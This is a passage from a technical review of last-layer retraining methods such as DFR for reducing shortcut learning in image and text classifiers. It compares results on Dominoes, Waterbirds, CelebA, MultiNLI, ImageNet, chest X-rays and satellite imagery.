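Networks trained with unrelated digits score 95.6%, which is a more realistic target than 100%. DFR closes a little under half the gap between ordinary training and that target. This supports the premise that DFR makes the network rely less on the spurious feature and more on the core feature, but the digit still substantially affects the output.

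DFR is closer to the best result in accuracy than in core effect percentage. Deep Attention Reweighting correctly classifies 79.0% of images where the digit and photograph disagree. DFR achieves about 70% of that method's accuracy gain over ordinary training, but only 46% of its gain in core effect percentage. Group DRO was almost exactly as accurate as Deep Attention Reweighting, but without a core effect percentage for Group DRO, we can't tell whether it depends as little on the digit.

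The core effect percentage compares the sizes of two changes in the output. It doesn't count how often a different digit changes the predicted class. It is also hard to apply to ordinary photographs, because researchers can't swap their core and spurious parts as easily.

### What averaging over positions does

The last convolutional layer of a ResNet produces a feature map for each unit, giving the unit's response at every position in the image. The final linear layer receives only the average of each map.

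Suppose a unit's response is 4 throughout the digit's half of one image and 2 throughout the photograph's half. In a second image, the responses are 2 and 4. The average over each image is 3, so the last layer can't use this unit to distinguish the two photographs. A linear layer that received the two halves separately could give zero weight to the digit's half and use the photograph's.

The measurements on Dominoes fit this example. After ordinary training, whole feature maps had core effect percentages around 50%, which means they responded to both the digit and the photograph. At single positions within a map, the percentages were often close to 0% or 100%, so the two kinds of information were largely separate until the averaging step mixed them.

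*Deep Attention Reweighting* trains a small attention module and a new last layer on the same 1,000 balanced images that DFR uses, and keeps the convolutional layers frozen. The module calculates the weight of each position from the image's feature maps, so it can follow a core feature that appears in different places. The core effect percentage rises from 81.6% with DFR to 95.2%, about the same as for a network trained without the shortcut. A shortage of balanced images therefore can't be the main reason for DFR's lower score.

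When researchers trained the same module to predict the digit instead, the core effect percentage was 6.1%. The frozen feature maps thus contained both kinds of information in a form the module could separate. A suitable classifier could almost entirely avoid depending on the shortcut, but the feature maps still encoded it.

On the paper's six main datasets, the new pooling step improved minority-group accuracy over DFR by 1.2 to 4.0 points. It made little difference on colored digits, where shape and color occupy the same positions, so no choice of positions can separate them. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) also found that shortcuts affect the whole network, not just the averaging step. Shallow layers mostly encode spurious features, while deep layers mostly contribute to the loss of core features.

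### Removing the shortcut without retraining the last layer

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (April 2026) tried to separate mixed units after the averaging step. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's features using more units, only a few of which are active for any one image. Ahsan and colleagues ranked these new units by how strongly their activity correlated with the shortcut and set the top 1% to zero. They then converted the result back into ordinary features and passed it to the original last layer with its weights unchanged.

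With 200 labeled images per group, worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50 rose from 67.9% to 83.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 83.4% for DFR. On skin lesions, it rose from 33.5% to 74.8%, compared with 73.0% for DFR. The original last layer already gave the core features enough weight to reach these scores once the shortcut contributed less. This fairly directly supports the idea that the shortcut's excess influence causes the errors.

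The results for AlexNet were weaker. With the same number of labels, muting the units most associated with the shortcut gave 50.3% on Waterbirds and 58.9% on skin lesions, while DFR, which trains a new last layer, gave 57.0% and 66.1%.

### Fitting a biased last layer again

The frozen features may still encode the shortcut even if DFR's predictions hardly depend on it. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) tested what happens if someone later fits another last layer to biased data. They froze the feature extractors of ResNet-18s trained on CelebA and fitted new last layers to the original training set, where blond men are rare. They also fitted new last layers to balanced data and trained separate linear classifiers to predict gender from the features.

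The table shows worst-group accuracy with each last layer, then the gender classifier's accuracy. The bottom row is for Group DRO with an added penalty on the distance between the average feature vectors of men and women with the same hair color.

| First training | Its own last layer | New layer, balanced data | New layer, biased data | Gender classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 43.9% | 83.3% | 40.0% | 93.2% |
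| DFR | 80.6% | 80.2% | 42.2% | 91.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 81.3% | 40.7% | 92.5% |
| Group DRO with penalty | 88.0% | 84.4% | 64.1% | 72.2% |

The result for DFR is unsurprising, because DFR doesn't change the feature extractor that ordinary training produced. A biased last layer on those features should perform much like the original one. (The two rows differ slightly because Deng and colleagues trained the extractors separately.) Similarly, in the two-feature example, refitting on the 95% data would restore the original weights, even though the core and spurious features have separate coordinates. Failing this test therefore doesn't show that features are entangled.

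Group DRO's result is more informative because the method trains every layer for the worst group, yet its features supported a biased classifier almost as readily as ordinary ones did. This fits Izmailov and colleagues' earlier finding that most of Group DRO's advantage comes from its last layer. Resuming ordinary training of the whole network had a similar effect, with worst-group accuracy falling to 43.7% for DFR and 42.6% for Group DRO after 30 more passes over the biased data.

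Gender probably does not explain the whole drop. The biased training set also has few blond people of either gender, and Deng and colleagues did not balance the classes. In LaBonte and colleagues' refits on CelebA, class balancing alone greatly improved worst-group accuracy. A class-balanced version of the *BiasFlow* test would help separate the effect of gender from that of class imbalance.

With a biased last layer, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.7% to 64.1%, so changing the features can make them more resistant to a biased refit. But a linear classifier could still recover gender from the features with 72.2% accuracy, while always answering "female" would be right for about 58% of the training set.

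None of this changes the predictions of DFR's balanced last layer. Deng and colleagues say that their test concerns a later biased layer and is not evidence of a defect in DFR's own classifier. The practical risk arises when someone reuses the extractor for a new task or continues training it on biased data.

### What the original claim requires

Kirichenko and colleagues can accept most of these findings. Their central claim was that core features can be decoded after ordinary training. They did not claim that the spurious features are absent, or that each unit responds to only one kind of feature. They say that the refitted Waterbirds classifier relies "primarily" on the bird, and that DFR reduces the impact of spurious features. A core effect percentage of 81.6% and the additivity of the network's scores are compatible with both statements.

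They also make a stronger claim, that the problem lies in the weights on the features and not in the features, although they accept that better training could improve the features. The Dominoes results count against this claim. With the convolutional layers frozen and the same balanced images, a network retrained with DFR still relied much more on the digit than one retrained with a method that changed how the network pooled its feature maps. Reweighting the pooled features could not fully correct the problem, because averaging had already mixed the digit with the photograph.

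## Where retraining the last layer recovers less

On some datasets, retraining the last layer leaves accuracy low, not just some dependence on the shortcut. The frozen features must be the cause for this to count against the claim that ordinary training learns core features. Accuracy can also stay low because researchers fitted the new layer badly, or because the task doesn't have the kind of shortcut that balancing removes.

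### The gap on MultiNLI

In 2022, DFR reached 74.7% on MultiNLI, 3 points below the best Group DRO result. The gap may exist because ordinary training gave BERT weaker core features than Group DRO did, because equal groups are the wrong balance for this dataset, or because the validation set has too few pairs with a negation word.

Weaker features are an unlikely cause. When Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer on both kinds of features, the results were within a point of each other. Qiao's group later reached 78.5% by training a last layer on features from ordinary training.

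The evidence for poor balance is better. In the group-ratio experiment in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, making the groups more equal lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with the amount of data held fixed. Qiao's result is consistent with this, although that method also reweighted individual pairs within each group.

A shortage of negation examples is harder to rule out. DFR fits the last layer to 613 pairs from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted it on training data that included minority pairs new to the network. This let them use 1,521 pairs per group, and they got 73.0%, so more examples didn't help. But that network had never trained on the minority groups, which may have made its features slightly worse. Qiao's group fitted the layer to only about 150 entailment pairs with a negation word, but used group-labeled validation data to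 choose the weights. Refitting the last layer of one network with different numbers of negation pairs would settle the question.

The features matter more for the highest score a model can reach. The table also includes the scores before the refit for the four language models Izmailov and colleagues trained on MultiNLI.

| Network | Mean accuracy before refit | Worst group before refit | Worst group after refit | Gain |
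|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-Base | 82.3% | 66.1% | 73.8% | 7.7 |
| BERT-Large | 84.6% | 70.6% | 76.6% | 6.0 |
| DeBERTa-Base | 88.9% | 80.4% | 82.3% | 1.9 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 90.2% | 81.2% | 84.8% | 3.6 |

DeBERTa-Base with its original last layer beats BERT with Qiao's retrained last layer. Better features helped more than retraining the last layer did, and they left less for retraining to correct.

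The same researchers also produced a clear case of missing features by raising the weight decay in BERT-Base's first training run. Raising it from 0 to 3 lowered worst-group accuracy after the refit from 73.8% to 66.0%, while the worst-group accuracy of a linear layer at detecting negation words rose from 83.6% to 94.4%. At a weight decay of 10, the refit reached only 39.9%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

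### A refit that made BERT worse

In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava reported a much worse result on MultiNLI. They drew balanced groups from the training set using the shortcut patterns their procedure had confirmed, then refitted the last layer with an L2 penalty. For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole network on the same kind of balanced groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the spread across three runs.

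| Network | Original | Last layer refitted | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-Base | 62.1 ± 4.1% | 37.9 ± 8.1% | 68.6 ± 2.9% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 71.3 ± 5.0% | 70.9 ± 3.5% | 74.0 ± 3.3% |

The hardest group, neutral pairs with a negation word, has only 87 examples in this test set, so BERT's 24-point drop amounts to about 21 pairs. The drop is still much larger than the spread between runs.

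Retraining produced a worse last layer than BERT's original one, which scored 62.1% on the same features. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a frozen network with a new last layer is too inflexible for this task, because the shortcuts are syntactic patterns spread across all three labels. But the original last layer was just as inflexible, so inflexibility can't explain the drop.

The cause of the failure is less clear. The refit reused examples the network had already trained on, but Kirichenko and colleagues did the same and still got 71.5%. The balancing may have contributed, since Ravuru and Srivastava equalized the groups for each pattern separately and then pooled the results, which doesn't guarantee that negation is balanced overall.

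They also tried a version closer to the original DFR, with an L1 penalty and an average over 20 random subsets. In three runs with BERT, accuracy on the ordinary MultiNLI test was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7%. Four of the weights linked to shortcuts had changed sign in the worst run, compared with one in the middle run and none in the best. After a sign change, a cue could count against the label it used to support. RoBERTa's results barely varied between runs.

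The L2 refit did reduce BERT's dependence on the shortcuts. When Ravuru and Srivastava edited the patterns out of a text, the predicted probabilities changed 62% less than before the refit, the same reduction as from fine-tuning the whole network. Some of this reduction could reflect lower confidence, since a classifier that gives every label a similar probability has less room to change. The refit procedure also raised RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 55.7% to 72.1%.

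There is little evidence on larger language models. BERT-Base has about 110 million parameters and RoBERTa-Base has about 125 million. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* also used BERT-Base in its December 2025 experiments. In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer of DeBERTa-Large, which has about 400 million parameters. It appears to be the largest language model with published last-layer retraining results on MultiNLI.

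*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tests supervised fine-tuning and two methods based on preference data on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. It doesn't test last-layer retraining, so it leaves open whether that would work at this scale. But its results show that size alone doesn't prevent reliance on spurious correlations. On one instruction-following task with a spurious ratio of 90%, the largest model scored 31.4% after supervised fine-tuning and the smallest scored 33.8%.

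### Texture and shape on ImageNet

Networks trained on ImageNet often classify objects by texture. Researchers measure this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the percentage of these images that a network classifies by shape.

Kirichenko and colleagues tried to increase shape bias with Stylized ImageNet, which uses style transfer to replace the texture in each photograph. They froze a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet and retrained its last layer on about 1.2 million stylized images, or on stylized and ordinary images together. The table compares these retrained networks with networks that had all their layers trained on the same images.

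| What was trained | Images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Whole network | ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Last layer only | stylized | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Whole network | stylized | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Last layer only | both | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network | both | 34.7% | 74.6% |

Retraining the last layer on stylized images alone produced 21% of the increase in shape bias that came from training the whole network. It still caused 69% of the loss in ordinary accuracy, 10.9 points compared with 15.7.

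The refit did better with both kinds of image, with 69% of the increase for about the same loss in accuracy. But it recovered much less robustness to image corruptions such as blur and noise. Accuracy on ImageNet-C, which measures this robustness, rose from 39.8% to 40.7% with the refit and to 45.7% with full training.

With more than a million images, a shortage of data can't be the main problem. The ImageNet features may contain too little information about shape, or may mix it with texture. The two networks may also differ mainly in which textures they can detect. A network trained only on stylized images is unlikely to learn to detect natural textures such as fur, whereas the frozen ImageNet network can still detect them. These textures are rare in stylized images, so the refit has little data for setting the weights on the units that detect them. Those units could then have a large effect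 when a test image contains fur. Kirichenko and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

A network with a low shape bias may still have learned shape features. One network trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet had a shape bias of only 20.5%, yet it was more accurate than the ordinary network on ImageNet and on both robustness tests. Earlier researchers had also found that it transferred better to another vision task. Kirichenko and colleagues take this as a sign that the last layer can favor texture even when the features represent shape well.

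### Backgrounds on ImageNet

Retraining the last layer works better for reducing reliance on backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. As a baseline, they froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a last layer to 45,000 ordinary photographs. This classifier was about 92% accurate on objects against black, so the features already contained useful information about the objects. Its accuracy was lower, at 86%, on objects against random backgrounds.

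They then fitted new last layers to images with random backgrounds, either alone or together with ordinary photographs. To measure dependence on the background, they replaced the background of each test image with seven alternatives, including paintings and plain colors. The baseline's prediction stayed the same in 87.5% of cases. This rose to 92.4% after refitting on random backgrounds alone and 93.1% after including ordinary photographs, so the share of predictions that changed fell by 39% and 45% respectively. The refit that included ordinary photographs lost only a little accuracy on them.

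Kirichenko and colleagues also report how often the predicted class matched the background's class instead of the object's. This rate fell from 14.8% to 11.2% and 11.7% after the refit. But 14.8% is slightly higher than the baseline's total error rate on such images, so the count probably includes images where the object and background belong to the same class. With nine classes, about 11% of images would match this way by chance. If the count does include them, the refitted classifiers almost never mistook the background's class for the object's.

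The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because shape bias and unchanged predictions are different measures. Still, a refit could plausibly handle backgrounds better than texture, because an object and its background occupy different parts of an image. An object's shape and texture occupy the same part, which may make their features harder for a linear layer to separate.

### Using features from every layer

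A network may compute a core feature in an earlier layer and discard it before the last one. To recover such features, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, adapted a method for reusing pretrained networks called Head2Toe. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the whole network by ERM, as in DFR.
2. Join the outputs of all its layers into one long feature vector, and fit a linear classifier to it on group-balanced data.
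3. Score each feature by the size of its weights, and keep only a top percentage.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to the selected features on group-balanced validation data.

The classifier in step 2 uses a group lasso penalty, λ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖₂, where wⱼ contains the weights from feature j to every class and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty pushes all of an unhelpful feature's weights to zero together, so the classifier keeps a feature only if it helps the classification as a whole.

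The table gives worst-group accuracy over five runs. HAM10000 is a collection of skin lesion images.

| Dataset | DFR | Features from all layers | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA | 86.0 ± 0.7% | 88.6 ± 0.5% | +2.6 |
| HAM10000 | 67.3 ± 2.6% | 69.7 ± 1.8% | +2.4 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 90.9 ± 0.5% | −1.9 |

The CelebA gain is large compared with the spread between runs, but it only raises the score to about the 88.3% that DFR achieved in 2022, so some of the gain may come from a weak baseline. On HAM10000, the gain is about the size of the spread between runs. Hameed and colleagues suggest that Waterbirds didn't benefit because ImageNet features already work well on it. The longer feature vector may also have given the classifier more ways to fit a small balanced set by chance.

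These results are weak evidence that networks discard core features. Most of the selected features came from late layers, and Hameed and colleagues didn't apply the same selection method to last-layer features alone, so part of the gain could come from the selection itself. When they selected features using unbalanced data, more came from early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features there.

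### When the core feature is noisy

Ordinary training sometimes makes the core feature harder to recover. Ye and colleagues prove that this can happen when the core feature predicts the label less reliably than the spurious feature does. Their proof is for a two-layer linear network that predicts a number instead of a class.

A simplified version has one core feature c and one spurious feature s. The label is y = c + ε_core, and in the training data s = y + ε_spu, where the two noise terms have standard deviations η_core and η_spu. In the test data, s is only noise, ε_spu. The best prediction on the training data is

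αc + (1 − α)s, with α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

The noisier the core feature, the less weight it gets. If the feature extractor outputs only this mixture, a refit can't change the proportions. It can divide the mixture by α to restore c to full strength, but on the test data this gives

c + (η_core² / η_spu²) · ε_spu

If η_core is 0.5 and η_spu is 1, the refit adds a quarter of the spurious noise, and the expected squared error is 1.25 times the lowest possible. If the values are reversed, the refit adds four times the spurious noise, and the error is five times the lowest possible. A refit could reduce that error by restoring less of c, but then the core feature would have too little influence.

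To test the theory, Ye and colleagues added label noise to image datasets. They refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network before and after training it on each dataset, so any difference came from that training. In their version of Dominoes, the photograph and the digit each had between 0% and 20% noise. Training improved the refitted score by 6.7 points when the photograph was less noisy than the digit. As the photograph became noisier or the digit less noisy, the gain shrank and then became a 12-point loss. Memorizing wrong labels could explain why noise in the photograph lowered the score, but not why the result also depended on noise in the digit.

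On Waterbirds, they flipped up to 10% of the labels but kept the share of training images whose background disagreed with the label at 5%. They added no noise to the test labels. They divided the test images into two groups by background instead of the usual four, so these worst-group accuracies aren't comparable with standard benchmark scores.

| Labels flipped | Features from ordinary training | Fixed ImageNet features | Freeze then Train |
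|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| 8% | 88.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 92.4% |

Features from ordinary training became worse than fixed ImageNet features between 4% and 6% label noise, close to the 5% that the theory predicts. Noisy labels in the refit can't explain this, because the classifiers on fixed features were fit to equally noisy labels and hardly changed.

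The results on CelebA gave weaker support. Ye and colleagues removed some images so that gender disagreed with the label in about 6% of those that remained. The benefit of training on CelebA fell from 2.5 points with no added noise to 0.5 points with 10% added noise, but never became a loss.

Their remedy, Freeze then Train, keeps some features that don't depend on the labels. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which a pretrained network's features vary most, and freezes a set of those directions. It then trains a second copy of the network on the labels to supply the remaining features, and refits the last layer on both sets. In the Waterbirds experiment, they froze a quarter of the features.

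On Waterbirds with 10% noise, the remedy scored 4.8 points higher than ordinary training. Averaged over all noise levels, the gain was 1.7 points on Waterbirds, 0.3 on CelebA and 4.1 on Dominoes. But fixed ImageNet features alone did slightly better than the remedy on Waterbirds at 10% noise, so in that case the remedy mostly preserved bird features the network had already learned in pretraining. It would help less if the pretrained network lacked the core feature.

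Robust training doesn't necessarily give better results when labels are noisy. Just Train Twice, which trains a second network with more weight on the first network's errors, scored only 78.6% on Waterbirds with 10% label noise after the same last-layer retraining. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the extra weight the method gives to mislabeled examples.

### Chest X-rays

Izmailov and colleagues also tested refitting on two specialized kinds of image that look little like ImageNet photographs. One is chest X-rays, from the CXR-14 dataset, where the task is to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Many patients with this condition already have a chest drain, a tube used to treat it, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease.

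They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 50%. They calculated it separately for sick patients with and without a drain, and reported the lower figure. Refitting the last layer raised this figure from 68.8% to 71.6% after ordinary training, and from 71.3% to 72.5% after training with balanced classes.

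These gains are probably small because, as far as Izmailov and colleagues know, no healthy patient in the dataset has a drain, so a drain is never a false sign of illness. The hard part is ranking sick patients without a drain above healthy patients. Neither group has a drain, so changing the weight on drains doesn't change how the network ranks them.

The missing group also makes a group-balanced refit impossible, so Izmailov and colleagues fitted the last layer to all the validation images, which included 10,714 healthy patients, 300 sick patients with a drain and only 204 without one. Detecting drains still helps classify these images. With so few examples of sick patients without a drain, a low score after the refit doesn't show whether the features lack information about the disease.

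### Satellite images

The satellite image dataset WILDS-FMOW covers 62 types of building or land use. Its groups are five world regions, so worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the region where the model is least accurate. The training set has 34,816 images from Europe but only 1,582 from Africa. The training images date from before 2016, while the validation and test images are from 2016 and 2017.

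The aim here is to do well in every region rather than to ignore the region. Refitting the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each region raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 41.6% after ordinary training and from 33.1% to 42.5% after Group DRO with early stopping. The best network, a ConvNeXt Small pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, reached 50.6%, beating the previous record of 47.6%, but it was still wrong about half the time in its worst region.

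Some of the gain probably comes from newer images rather than regional balance. This was the only dataset where refitting improved Group DRO with early stopping, and Izmailov and colleagues attribute that improvement to the validation images coming from the same years as the test images. A refit on older images with the same regional balance would show how much the dates matter.

The small balanced set may also limit the refit. The smallest region has 693 validation images, so a balanced subset has 3,465 in total, or about 11 per class in each region. The features learned in the first training run also affect the refitted score, which was 30% when that run blended pairs of images (MixUp) and 42% when it used no augmentation.

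### Failures by cause

The table groups the main cases by their most likely cause. Scores are worst-group accuracies unless the table gives another measure.

| Likely cause | Case | Result | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent or weak core feature | Dominoes with cars and trucks, perfect shortcut | No better than a network trained only on digits | Strong, because the control had never seen the photographs |
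| | Waterbirds with 10% of labels flipped | 87.6%, down from 95.0% | Strong, because fixed features stayed at 93.1% |
| | MultiNLI with high weight decay | 39.9%, down from 73.8% | Fairly strong, because only the first training run changed |
| Feature lost in late layers | Dominoes, averaging over positions | Weighting positions improved accuracy over DFR | Strong, because the convolutional layers stayed frozen |
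| | CelebA, features from all layers | 86.0% to 88.6% | Weak, because DFR has scored 88.3% elsewhere |
| Wrong weights | MultiNLI with equal groups | 74.7%, compared with 78.5% for better weights | Fairly strong, though the first training runs differed slightly |
| | BERT refit by Ravuru and Srivastava | 62.1% to 37.9% | Strong, because the original last layer did better |
| Different kind of shift | Chest X-rays | AUC from 68.8% to 71.6% | Fairly strong, because the drain never misleads |
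| | Satellite images | 31.4% to 41.6% | Partial, because features and data also limit the score |
| Unknown | Shape bias on ImageNet | 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for full training | Weak features, mixed features and natural textures all remain possible |
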